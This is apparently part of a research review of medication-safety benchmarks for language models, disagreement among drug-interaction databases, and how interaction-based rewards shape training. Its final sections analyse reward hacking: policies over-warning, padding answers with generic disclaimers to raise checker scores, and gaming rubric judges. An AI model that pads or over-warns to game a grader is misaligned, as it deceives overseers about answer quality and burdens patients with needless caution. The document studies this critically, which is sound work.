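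The rules come from the Beers Criteria, US and Australian guidance on drugs in pregnancy, and the KIDs List of drugs that can be unsafe for children. A language model first drafted a record for each rule with the drug, the patients it covers, the deciding facts, the recommended action and any exceptions. People then checked every field against the original source and corrected any errors. Ordinary code generated the questions from these records, and experts reviewed each question. They initially agreed on whether a question was valid 85.3% of the time, and they discarded questions they could not settle. This procedure is stricter than the one for MedGuideX's decision trees, which only a language model compared with the guidelines.

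The 28 models in the test answered from memory, so the results apply to policy models, or to judges without a reference. An answer counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right set of options. In the table, "rule applies" and "rule doesn't apply" are subsets of the questions with a changed fact. The last column gives the share of linked pairs in which the model got both versions right.

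| Model | Fixed patient | Changed fact | Rule applies | Rule doesn't apply | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Average of all 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

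All the models did worse when a fact changed, and 25 of the 28 applied rules more reliably than they dropped them when they no longer applied. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly better at dropping them, so the gap is not inevitable. The answer format may also contribute, because the right answer is often "none of the above" once a rule stops applying, and models may choose that option too rarely.

In one question, a 73-year-old man has a creatinine clearance of 52, and the model must say which of several painkillers needs a lower dose. The rule for lowering the dose of tramadol applies only below 30, so the correct answer is "none of the above". Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the 52 and identified the correct answer, but then argued that tramadol can build up in people with reduced kidney function and chose tramadol. This was typical of responses that wrongly kept applying a rule, of which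 85.6% mentioned the changed fact and 69.8% still selected the same drugs as before.

Accuracy after a change also depended on the kind of fact that decided the answer:

| Deciding fact | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 84.5% |
| Kidney function or dose threshold | 51.5% |
| Age threshold | 46.8% |
| Drug interaction | 39.1% |
| Several clinical facts together | 37.7% |
| Another medical condition | 30.0% |

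Pregnancy is an easy trigger to catch because a single stated fact often leads directly to a familiar warning. Interactions are hard to recall from memory, but looking up two named drugs in a database is one of the simplest checks a grader can make. Low accuracy on interactions is therefore more a sign that graders need a reference than a measure of how well a grounded grader would do.

A judge model that reasons like Lingshu-32B would penalize some correct answers, such as the policy saying that the man's tramadol dose needs no change. The linked questions could serve as training prompts. If the policy were rewarded only when it got both versions right, it would get no reward for always warning or never warning.

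### Choosing a drug in a consultation

In MedPIC-Bench, the question usually states the deciding fact plainly, whereas patients often mention it in passing. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce such passing mentions in *RxSafeBench*, using simulated consultations. They collected 6,725 contraindications, 28,781 interactions and 14,906 links between drugs and the conditions they treat. Language models then wrote conversations between doctors and patients that included one of these contraindications or interactions. The tested model read the conversation and chose between a drug unrelated to the symptoms, one that would treat them but was unsafe for this patient, and one that would treat them safely.

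The benchmark has 1,063 contraindication cases and 1,380 interaction cases. The eight models tested are all old by current standards, and they answered without looking anything up.

| Model | Contraindications | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.3% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | 42.9% | 30.4% |
| Average of all eight | 44.2% | 28.2% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The average for interactions is below chance. The models may have looked for a drug that matched the symptoms and chosen the unsafe one. This would fit Rayeed and colleagues' finding that, even when the fact was in Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-14B scored 84.2% on drugs' uses but only 40.0% on their contraindications.

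Another explanation is that some of the answers marked correct are wrong. Zhao and colleagues found the safe option by searching for a drug that treats the same condition and whose records don't list the danger in the conversation. This method treats a missing entry as evidence of safety, and the drug could still endanger the patient in a different way. GPT-4 scored the cases for realism and accuracy and selected the best ones. A reward based on these answers would teach the policy to prefer drugs with incomplete records.

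Models did worse on interactions than on contraindications. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to interactions being less explicit in the conversations, and conclude that implied dangers are harder to recognize than stated ones. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in their drugs and questions. A direct test would give models the same patient and the same danger twice, once stated and once implied. The rules that missed every special-population risk in the hospital study are better evidence that facts outside the expected fields get overlooked.

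Newer models flag most unsafe medication orders when asked to judge an order. In *A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models on Hospital Medication Safety*, Proulx, Daines and colleagues (2026) tested 40 frontier models in April 2026 on 492 scenarios. The experts who wrote the scenarios also contributed to a yearly test that more than 2,000 US hospitals use. Depending on the model, the models caught between 81.4% and 100% of the unsafe orders and correctly did not flag between 6.1% and 81.8% of the safe ones.

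A model can score well on this test even if it can't tell safe orders from unsafe ones. Three models caught every unsafe order but also flagged over three quarters of the safe ones. The test has 311 unsafe scenarios and 181 safe ones, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 77.5%, one point below the lowest-scoring model's 78.5%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 92.3%. The tested models could serve as policies or judges, and a developer choosing a judge should compare false-alarm rates as well as recall.

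### Finding the problem and choosing the remedy

None of these tests shows whether a model that finds a danger then gives good advice. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, using patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside in England. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, review each patient's drugs without access to guidelines or a drug reference. They deliberately included many complex patients, and an experienced clinician assessed the model's findings and recommendations for 277 people.

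| Result for patients with a problem | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician found at least one problem | 206 | 100% |
| The system flagged the patient | 206 | 100% |
| It identified all the problems correctly | 121 | 58.7% |
| It also recommended the right intervention | 71 | 34.5% |

Cruz and Rey-Blanco summarize this study's results as 100% sensitivity and 46.9% complete resolution. The 46.9% is the share of all 277 patients for whom the system's output was fully correct, including 59 who had no problem and whom it rightly left alone. Among patients with a problem, the output was fully correct for only about a third.

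The perfect detection rate also partly reflects the study's design, because the clinician saw the system's output before judging each case. When Normand and colleagues repeated the review ten times, the system flagged previously flagged patients again 96.4% of the time, but left previously unflagged patients unflagged only 62.9% of the time. At those rates, a new run would miss about seven of the 206 patients with problems and wrongly flag about 26 of the other 71, compared with 12 in the original run. The expected accuracy of a new run was 87.8%, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician saw, which suggests that the output influenced the clinician's verdicts.

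The methotrexate case shows that a system can detect an interaction correctly and still give poor advice. A patient was taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, for a rheumatic disease. The patient was also taking naproxen, an NSAID. NSAIDs can slow the removal of methotrexate from the body, and the system identified this interaction. It recommended withholding the methotrexate, apparently until the patient had received counselling about alcohol. The clinician objected that withholding it could cause a relapse and that a specialist should be consulted first.

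An interaction record alone can't distinguish a good remedy from this one:

| Advice | Does the listed pair remain? | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop naproxen | No | More pain, unless another painkiller works |
| Stop methotrexate | No | Relapse of the disease |
| Ask the specialist before changing the methotrexate | Yes, for now | The interaction continues until the specialist replies |

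A reward that only counts listed pairs would give full marks for stopping either drug and would penalize the advice the clinician wanted. To score the answer properly, a grader would also need to know why the patient takes each drug, what happens if they stop, and who should make the decision.

The system's instructions probably contributed to this failure. They required an action that would eliminate the danger, and a referral to a specialist didn't count unless it stated what should happen. Their example of a correct answer began "Stop verapamil immediately". The only failure the clinician classed as potentially severe was a recommendation to stop verapamil immediately. The patient had heart failure, in which verapamil is contraindicated, but she also had an irregular heart rhythm, and the verapamil may have been controlling her heart rate. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that asking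 for decisive action may have made the system overconfident. A reward that defined a good intervention in the same way would reinforce this behaviour in training.

The system also recommended that a 76-year-old woman stop amitriptyline at once, when she should have reduced it gradually. It told another woman to stop her contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative, which would have left her at risk of pregnancy. The clinician judged that 91.8% of the failures would cause no harm or only mild harm if someone followed the advice without checking it.

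Normand and colleagues attribute only 25 of the 178 failures to factual errors, and the other 153 to poor use of context. A drug reference would prevent some of the factual errors, such as the three cases in which the system misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. But a good reference could probably prevent more than 25 failures, since some of the other 153 came from applying a dosing rule without all its conditions.

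### Which dangers get through

Grounded checks are most dependable when the danger is a listed pair or has a clear trigger, and the relevant facts are in the patient's profile. Normand and colleagues used ten fixed prescribing rules to select some of their patients, and the clinician then decided whether each one needed an intervention. They later excluded two rules they had implemented incorrectly. The table gives the results for six of the remaining eight rules and the total for all eight.

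| Rule | Cases in which the clinician agreed |
|---|---|
| NSAID with a peptic ulcer | 9 of 9 |
| Diltiazem or verapamil with heart failure | 6 of 6 |
| Methotrexate without folic acid | 7 of 9 |
| Beta blocker with asthma | 6 of 10 |
| Antipsychotic with dementia | 5 of 9 |
| Methotrexate without liver tests | 5 of 10 |
| All eight rules | 51 of 73 |

These rules are similar to what a simple grader would use. They worked perfectly for two familiar contraindications but were much less reliable when the decision depended on why the patient needed the drug or whether a test was overdue. In a further analysis of 52 confirmed cases, the language model named the specific danger in 43 and recommended the right action in 40 (77%). This standard is more lenient than the one behind the 34.5%, which required the system to find every problem the patient had, but the result suggests that clear, listed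 dangers are also easier to resolve.

Applying thresholds is hard for language models but easy for code, provided that the profile contains the measurement and the entry contains the right limit. In 11 of Normand and colleagues' patients, the system applied a threshold that contradicted UK guidelines, a mistake that a lookup would correct.

A grader can't check a rule that combines several facts by looking up one drug and one condition. A 68-year-old man took 5 mg of apixaban, an anticoagulant, twice a day, and his creatinine was 135 µmol/L. The system recommended a lower dose because of his kidneys, but the guideline calls for that only if the patient is also at least 80 or weighs no more than 60 kg. If a grader stores the rule as "apixaban, high creatinine, reduce the dose", it will penalize the correct dose and reward a lower one that may protect him less well against clots. Patients on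 many drugs are likely to need more such judgements. The system's average score was 0.83 out of 1 for people on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more, although age and other illnesses may explain much of that difference.

Grounded checks can also miss facts that a patient's record only implies. One 39-year-old woman had type 1 diabetes, but her primary care record listed no insulin, and the system recommended that she start it urgently. Because she had type 1 diabetes, she must already have been receiving insulin, probably through a hospital clinic. A grader that read only her medication list would have made the same mistake, even with a better drug database.

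Interaction and contraindication records are least useful for catching harm from stopping a drug, because they describe what happens when a patient takes one. A grader could add a list of drugs that patients must reduce gradually, replace before stopping, or change only with a specialist's advice. It would then have to check every recommendation to stop a drug as carefully as a recommendation to start one.

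## How far interaction databases agree with one another

A grader that penalizes an answer for ignoring an interaction takes its labels from a particular database. Other databases may rate the same pair of drugs differently or omit it, so the choice of database affects which answers the policy learns to give.

### The same drugs in several databases

Researchers compare databases by entering the same drugs into each. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (Hecker, Frahm and colleagues, 2022) used the medication lists of 627 patients in Germany. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) used 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) draws on the entries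 for six anticoagulants in three databases used in Switzerland. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* (Suriyapakorn, Chairat and colleagues, 2019) covered 84 drugs that a Thai hospital used for problems such as high blood pressure, diabetes and high cholesterol. The Vietnamese study by Phan and colleagues covered the herbal medicines of 320 outpatients.

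| Study | Databases | Interactions in at least one | In all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hecker and colleagues | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 318 (18.9%) |
| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 107 (9.4%) |
| Coumau and colleagues | Lexicomp, Pharmavista, MediQ | 2,496 | 330 (13.2%) |
| Suriyapakorn and colleagues | Micromedex, Drugs.com | 1,285 | 561 (43.7%) |
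| Phan and colleagues | Lexicomp, Micromedex, Medscape, Stockley's (herbal) | 120 | 2 (1.7%) |

The overlap in the Thai study is larger partly because it compared only two databases and because Drugs.com takes some of its content from Micromedex. In the herbal study, 104 of the 120 interactions appeared in only one database. Those counts are uncertain because the published totals for the four databases add up to exactly 120, which would mean that no interaction appeared in more than one database.

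No database is always the most complete. MediQ, a Swiss product, listed the most interactions for the multiple sclerosis patients and the fewest for the six anticoagulants.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Databases, like physicians, sometimes agree by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two databases each rate 20 of the same 100 interactions as major, with 8 interactions on both lists. They agree on those 8 and on the 68 that neither rates as major, so the observed agreement is 76%. If each database's 20 were chosen at random, the expected agreement would be 68% (0.2 × 0.2 for major, plus 0.8 × 0.8 for the rest). Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. By a common convention, values from 0 (chance agreement) to 0.20 are "slight" and those from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair". Fleiss'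 kappa extends the idea to three or more databases.

For severity ratings, Fleiss' kappa was 0.16 in Shareef and colleagues' study and 0.13 in Coumau and colleagues' study. In the Swiss comparison, kappa was higher for high-risk interactions (0.40) than for moderate ones (0.05). Even so, of the 275 interactions that at least one database rated high-risk, all three gave that rating to only 12.

The other two reported values are below zero, at −0.055 for the Thai study and −0.065 for the herbal one. Phan and colleagues take theirs to mean that the databases agreed less often than random ratings would. But both studies counted only pairs listed in at least one database, which excludes agreement on pairs that no database lists. The 84 drugs in the Thai study make 3,486 pairs, about 2,200 of which are in neither database. Including these raises kappa from about zero to about 0.45. Of the 561 interactions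 in both databases, 481 (86%) had the same severity rating, so the disagreement was mostly about which pairs to list.

The multiple sclerosis study found the opposite pattern. Only 55 of the 318 shared interactions (17%) had the same severity in all three databases.

### Ratings and advice for the same interactions

The 107 interactions that all three databases list in the study by Shareef and colleagues allow a direct comparison of ratings and advice:

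| | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com | Same in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | | | | |
| Major | 65 (60.7%) | 17 (15.9%) | 24 (22.4%) | 10 |
| Moderate | 39 | 76 | 78 | 29 |
| Minor | 3 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| **Advice** | | | | |
| Avoid or substitute | 25 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Adjust the dose or schedule | 23 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Use with caution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor only | 40 | 74 | 71 | 30 |
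| No action | 1 | 13 | 4 | 1 |

Kappa for the advice was only 0.06, which overstates the disagreement. Only Micromedex used "use with caution" for these interactions, so the three databases could not agree on the 18 it put in that category. Kappa also treats a mismatch between "monitor" and "use with caution" as equal to one between "no action" and "avoid". Some of the conflicts are real, though. For example, Micromedex advises against combining atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, with the anticoagulant dabigatran, while Lexicomp and Drugs.com advise no action.

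Micromedex and Lexicomp also grade the evidence. They gave the same grade to only 49 of the 107 interactions (46%), which is about what chance would produce (kappa = −0.024). Their totals are similar, though, and Shareef and colleagues describe the evidence ratings as relatively consistent. Micromedex graded 61 interactions "fair" and 38 "good", while Lexicomp graded 68 "fair" and 28 "good".

Severity ratings varied even more in the multiple sclerosis study. Stockley's rated 264 of its 706 interactions as severe, Drugs.com 133 of 923, and MediQ 10 of 1,161. MediQ rated 110 of Stockley's severe interactions as mild. One of these was ibuprofen with paracetamol. Drugs.com did not list this interaction, and some pharmacies sell the two drugs in a single tablet.

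### Why the databases differ

There is no standard definition of an interaction. Hecker and colleagues explain that a few case reports may be enough for one database, while another relies on studies of how the body processes the drugs. Some entries are theoretical. For example, Stockley's and Drugs.com rate citalopram (an antidepressant) with fingolimod (a multiple sclerosis drug) as severe because the combination might disturb the heart's rhythm, but clinical studies found that abnormal heart tracings were no more common in patients who took fingolimod with this type of antidepressant than in those who took fingolimod without one.

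Publishers also treat uncertainty differently. Pharmavista has a category for combinations that are contraindicated "as a precaution", and it often gives a severe rating when the mechanism is unclear. Lexicomp reserves its highest rating for life-threatening risks. Coumau and colleagues found that combining dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug, with anticoagulants was rated high risk in Pharmavista, moderate in Lexicomp and low in MediQ. Ratings also vary because publishers consult sources that differ on how strongly some drugs block the enzymes that break down others.

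Some databases apply one entry to a whole class of drugs, such as antifungals, while others list only particular members. Databases also update their entries on different schedules and have less information about newer drugs. MediQ has four severity levels, Lexicomp five and Pharmavista six, so researchers have to merge levels before comparing the databases, which can create mismatches. Publishers may also include doubtful interactions because they fear liability for leaving one out, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

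Pharmavista omits combining two vitamin K antagonists (warfarin's class) because no clinician would plausibly prescribe both. That is reasonable for a tool for clinicians, but a language model might recommend the combination, and a grader built on Pharmavista would find no entry for it.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes only from drug names. In the Thai study, Micromedex listed major interactions with clonidine, diltiazem and verapamil separately for metoprolol succinate and metoprolol tartrate, two forms of the same blood pressure drug. Drugs.com listed the same three interactions under "metoprolol". The study counted these as six major interactions missing from Drugs.com and three missing from Micromedex. Converting the names to RxNorm ingredients would prevent this.

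### What the choice does to a reward

Suppose a reward requires the policy to mention every interaction rated "major". For the 107 shared interactions, that would mean 65 warnings with Micromedex, 24 with Drugs.com and 17 with Lexicomp. Among all interactions found in the 130 prescriptions, major ones averaged 2.6 per prescription in Micromedex, 0.9 in Drugs.com and 0.5 in Lexicomp. The developer's choice of database would therefore affect how cautious the model is, perhaps without the developer realizing it.

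The choice of database can also reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose the 71-year-old took rivaroxaban, a newer anticoagulant, instead of warfarin, and already used diclofenac, an NSAID. Micromedex rates this interaction as major, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor. If the reward also penalizes each unnecessary warning, an answer that mentions the interaction scores higher than an otherwise identical one under Micromedex, but lower under Lexicomp. GRPO would then reinforce the warning under Micromedex and discourage it under Lexicomp.

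Training a policy on one database and testing it against another can make the policy look much worse than it is. At most 17 interactions can be rated major in both Micromedex and Lexicomp. A policy that had learned Lexicomp's ratings perfectly would therefore have a recall of at most 26% when tested on the 65 interactions rated major in Micromedex. A policy that had learned Micromedex's ratings perfectly would, when tested against Lexicomp, wrongly flag at least 48 of the 90 interactions that are not major there, a false-alarm rate of at least 53%.

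### Requiring databases to agree

One remedy is to count an interaction as severe only if several databases do. The multiple sclerosis study shows how much the result depends on the rule:

| Rule for a "severe" label | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Severe in at least one database | 336 |
| Severe in Stockley's | 264 |
| Severe in Drugs.com | 133 |
| Severe in at least two databases | 65 |
| Severe in MediQ | 10 |
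| Severe in all three databases | 6 |

Hecker and colleagues recommend that clinicians check more than one database so that they miss fewer interactions. Clinicians can dismiss the extra results that don't matter, but a reward that required a warning for every result would require more warnings than a reward based on any single database.

Requiring all three databases to rate an interaction as severe removes almost all the interactions. The six that remain all involve citalopram. Requiring only two severe ratings would still drop ibuprofen with enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant, because only Drugs.com rates the pair as severe. Stockley's and MediQ rate it as moderate, so requiring at least a moderate rating from all three would keep it.

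A vote also requires independent databases, but Micromedex and Drugs.com are not independent of each other. Nor can a vote include a database that doesn't cover the drug in question. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* (Ungureanu, Popa and colleagues, 2024) checked 144 psychiatric drugs against 10 cancer drugs in three databases. A quarter of the 4,320 checks could not be completed because the database lacked the psychiatric drug. MediQ marks such combinations as not yet assessed, so a grader can leave them out of the vote.

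### Weighting by evidence

A developer could instead give well-documented interactions more weight in the reward. This would reduce the influence of purely theoretical entries. But the weights would again depend on the database, because Micromedex and Lexicomp agree on evidence grades no more often than they would by chance, and Drugs.com doesn't publish evidence grades.

A well-documented interaction can also be trivial. Lexicomp grades the evidence for aspirin with calcium carbonate, an antacid, as excellent but rates the interaction as minor and advises no action. Both databases grade the evidence for diclofenac with rivaroxaban as only fair, but the British study found extra bleeding in people who took NSAIDs with anticoagulants, so a low weight for that pair would be hard to justify. Interactions of new drugs would also get low weights, because few people have studied them.

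### Expert lists of high-priority interactions

Expert panels have drawn up short lists of interactions that should almost always prompt a warning. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider, 2015) describes a list from a panel convened for the US government's health IT office. The panel considered the severity ratings in existing databases, the consequences of each interaction, what makes a patient more susceptible, and whether other treatments are available. Its list has 360 pairs involving 86 drugs.

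Such a list avoids most trivial warnings but leaves out many real dangers. This one has 12 groups of interactions, including certain antidepressants taken together and some cholesterol drugs taken with HIV drugs, but none involves an anticoagulant. A grader that used only this list would give the policy no credit for telling the 71-year-old to avoid ibuprofen. There is also no single accepted list. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* cites another panel's list of 25 interactions between drugs that community pharmacies dispense.

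The lists may be more useful for testing a database before training begins. Peters and colleagues found 59% of the 360 pairs in DrugBank and 58% in NDF-RT, a US government source that has since stopped publishing interactions. Almost a quarter were in neither. Multum, a commercial database, contained 91% of them. These results date from 2014, so a developer would need to repeat the test on current versions. A database that passed could still lack important interactions that the panel left out.

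### Grading the advice instead of the severity

The severity label doesn't always match the advice, as with lamotrigine and valproate. Ungureanu and colleagues found some major interactions for which the advice was to monitor closely, and some moderate ones for which it was generally to avoid the combination. Rewarding the policy for giving the right advice, rather than the right severity label, would avoid this problem and make the policy's overall caution depend less on the database. In the anticoagulant study, the number of "major" interactions varied almost fourfold between databases, while the number with advice to avoid or substitute varied less than twofold, from 14 to 25.

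However, the databases often gave that advice for different interactions, and only two interactions received it from all three. A developer would still have to decide which database to follow when one advises avoiding a combination and another advises monitoring it.

A model could also easily earn a reward for the word "monitor" without helping anyone. *Quality Indicators of Pharmaceutical Care for Integrative Healthcare* describes a panel of 23 pharmacists, physicians and other experts who agreed on 15 elements that guidance on an interaction should contain. These include which patients are susceptible, what to manage, when to start, how to monitor and when to stop. A grader could instead check for the elements that matter to the patient, such as which signs of bleeding to watch for and whom to call.

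Even detailed advice can be wrong for the situation. For diclofenac with rivaroxaban, all three databases advise monitoring, though each rates the severity differently. That advice makes sense for a clinician who has decided a patient needs both drugs. But if the 71-year-old took rivaroxaban and asked whether he could start diclofenac for his knee, the grader would accept "yes, but watch for bleeding". The combination is on the STOPP list, and he could try paracetamol first.

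The grader needs the patient's details to reject that answer. Rule-based interaction systems typically ignore those details, according to *Advancing drug-drug interactions research*. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* describes rules that add information from a patient's health record to an interaction entry. A grader could use similar rules to decide when "monitor" should become "avoid".

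## How a reward for interaction warnings teaches a model to over-warn

A grader with an interaction database can easily detect a missing warning. Detecting a needless one is harder, because the grader needs the patient's details and a reference complete enough to rule out the danger. If a developer builds only the easy check, the reward penalizes missing warnings but not needless ones. This invites reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the developer meant the score to measure. The developer wants safe advice, but the policy can score well by attaching the same warnings to every answer, including answers to a healthy 30-year-old.

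### When a warning pays

Let p be the chance that a danger applies to the patient, as far as the policy can tell from the prompt. Missing a real danger costs m, and a needless warning costs f. On average, silence costs p × m and a warning costs (1 − p) × f. The policy therefore gains by warning whenever

p > f ÷ (m + f)

| Cost of a missed danger (m) | Cost of a needless warning (f) | Warn if the chance of danger exceeds |
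|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Any | 0 | 0% |

When the chance of danger is exactly at the 20% threshold, four out of five warnings are needless. The ratio m ÷ f is therefore the number of needless warnings the developer will accept to avoid one missed danger. When f is 0, needless warnings carry no penalty, so a warning raises the model's expected reward however unlikely the danger is.

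A low threshold causes over-warning when the policy can't reliably predict whether a danger applies, either because the prompt leaves out facts or because the model can't apply the rule. If the policy could make this prediction perfectly from every profile, the threshold would hardly matter. The threshold applies to each danger separately, so unnecessary warnings can add up. Suppose a short prompt doesn't establish whether any of 20 dangers apply, and each has a 6% chance of applying. At a threshold of 5%, the policy maximizes its expected reward by giving all 20 warnings, although on average only 1.2 of them apply.

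The penalties don't fully determine how much a trained model warns. Khosravi and colleagues' reward for MedGuardBench implies a warning threshold of roughly 40% to 50%, depending on how many risk categories the policy marks. This favours warning only slightly, yet training with GRPO raised the false-alarm rate for seven of their 12 models.

GRPO can also move the threshold, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose m is 4, f is 1, and two of the four sampled answers to a prompt contain the warning:

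| Patient | Reward with warning | Reward without | Warning's reward minus mean | Warning's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger applies | 0 | −4 | +2 | +1 |
| Danger doesn't apply | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

If the danger applies to 30% of such patients, the policy should warn, since 30% is above the 20% threshold. Before the division, the warning averages 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25, so training favours it. After the division, it averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training discourages it. The division cancels both penalties and raises the threshold to 50%.

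This is an extreme case, because the answers differ only in whether they warn. If they also differ in other qualities the grader scores, the threshold moves back towards 20%. Dividing by the spread over a whole batch, as Khosravi and colleagues do, preserves the ratio between the penalties. Neither of these helps when f is 0, because answers that differ only in a needless warning then get the same reward, so training never discourages the warning.

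### Padding an answer with true warnings

A claim checker can encourage needless warnings even if no part of the reward mentions warnings. The reward that Ji and colleagues used averages the checker's confidence over an answer's claims, weighting supported claims +1 and contradicted ones −1.5. Take an answer with one claim of each kind, both at a confidence of 0.9. Its score is (0.9 − 1.35) ÷ 2, or −0.225. The policy now adds generic warnings that are true of almost any medicine, such as "don't exceed the stated dose", and the checker supports each with the same confidence:

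| Generic warnings added | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.225 |
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.525 |
| 20 | 0.80 |

The false claim is still there, and it may be harder to notice among the warnings. In Ji and colleagues' full formula, four warnings would nearly double the reward if the answer matched the reference just as closely as before.

Deleting the false claim would raise the average to 0.9, higher than any amount of padding could. But the policy would first have to identify which claim was false, which padding doesn't require. With a strong checker, Ji and colleagues' policies mostly shortened their answers instead of padding them, perhaps because the reward gave no extra credit for length beyond 80 characters.

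Scoring an answer by its worst claim would stop the dilution. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) uses a similar method to evaluate models. Three judge models rate six kinds of risky language from 0 to 5, and the highest rating becomes the answer's overall risk. An instruction to stop insulin gets a 5 no matter how many harmless sentences surround it.

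Doshi didn't use this score for training, but training on it would create a different incentive to hedge. One of the six kinds is overconfident claims, and a claim counts as overconfident only if there is no hedge, such as "may" or "consult", in its own sentence or an adjacent one. A policy could avoid that rating by adding "consult your doctor" every few sentences. Another kind is telling a patient not to combine two drugs, so the policy could also lower its risk score by leaving out a necessary interaction warning.

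### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to have trained an advice-giving model directly on rewards from an interaction checker and measured how much it over-warned. Khosravi and colleagues trained classifiers that label a prescription safe or unsafe. *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* (2025) uses GRPO and a graph of interacting drugs, but its model outputs a list of drugs without warnings. The prediction that rewarding interaction warnings causes over-warning therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on experiments with a related kind of reward.

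Those experiments used rubrics, which are checklists of criteria written for each prompt. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. A criterion might be "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider", so a rubric can reward warnings much as an interaction checker would.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts. They sorted the rubric criteria into those that require the answer to include something and those that require it to leave something out, such as a false statement. The first kind carried 90.2% of the weight. The table shows how well the answers met the criteria before and after training.

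| Criteria | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Specific facts | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| All that require presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All that require absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Safety disclaimers improved more than any other category, probably because a policy can add a standard disclaimer without knowing much about the question. The rubric for each prompt asked for these disclaimers, so the improvement isn't direct evidence of over-warning. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't count disclaimers in answers that needed none. But the extra disclaimers didn't make the answers look safer to judges without a rubric, who rated safety at 5.76 out of 7 before training and 5.61 after.

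Without the rubric, the same three frontier models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, while judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8%. Ratings for conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80 and for factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00. Only completeness improved. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether answers that met more criteria contained more errors. Answers to harder prompts tend to meet fewer criteria and contain more errors, which would hide such a link, so the researchers compared each prompt's answers only with one another, at eight points during training. They did this for their own rubrics and for HealthBench's. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means a perfect one.

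| Criteria met | Number of incorrect claims | Share of claims that are incorrect | Number, HealthBench | Share, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 0.185 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.024 |
| All that require presence | 0.204 | −0.008 | 0.071 | −0.013 |
| All that require absence | −0.078 | −0.122 | −0.053 | −0.082 |

These correlations are weak. The largest, 0.204, accounts for about 4% of the variation in the number of incorrect claims. The correlations with the share of incorrect claims are near zero for disclaimers and for presence criteria as a whole, so answers that met more of these criteria had more errors mainly because they made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish causation. If the error rate stays the same as answers grow, a reward that averages over claims won't fall because of the extra errors.

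A weak judge makes the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier judges to check the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65%. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to accept a statement on the right topic in place of the required claim. For example, a judge might give credit for "some painkillers interact with other medicines" when the criterion requires a warning about ibuprofen with warfarin.

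The instructions for building medical rewards can favour warnings. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a prompt for generating deliberately worse versions of a health answer. Its suggestions include removing safety warnings or disclaimers and adding needless jargon, but not adding needless warnings.

### Changing how the criteria add up

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes it to adding up the criteria. When the criteria are summed, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the total as the correct decision about whether a patient needs an ambulance, and the reminder is far easier to produce.

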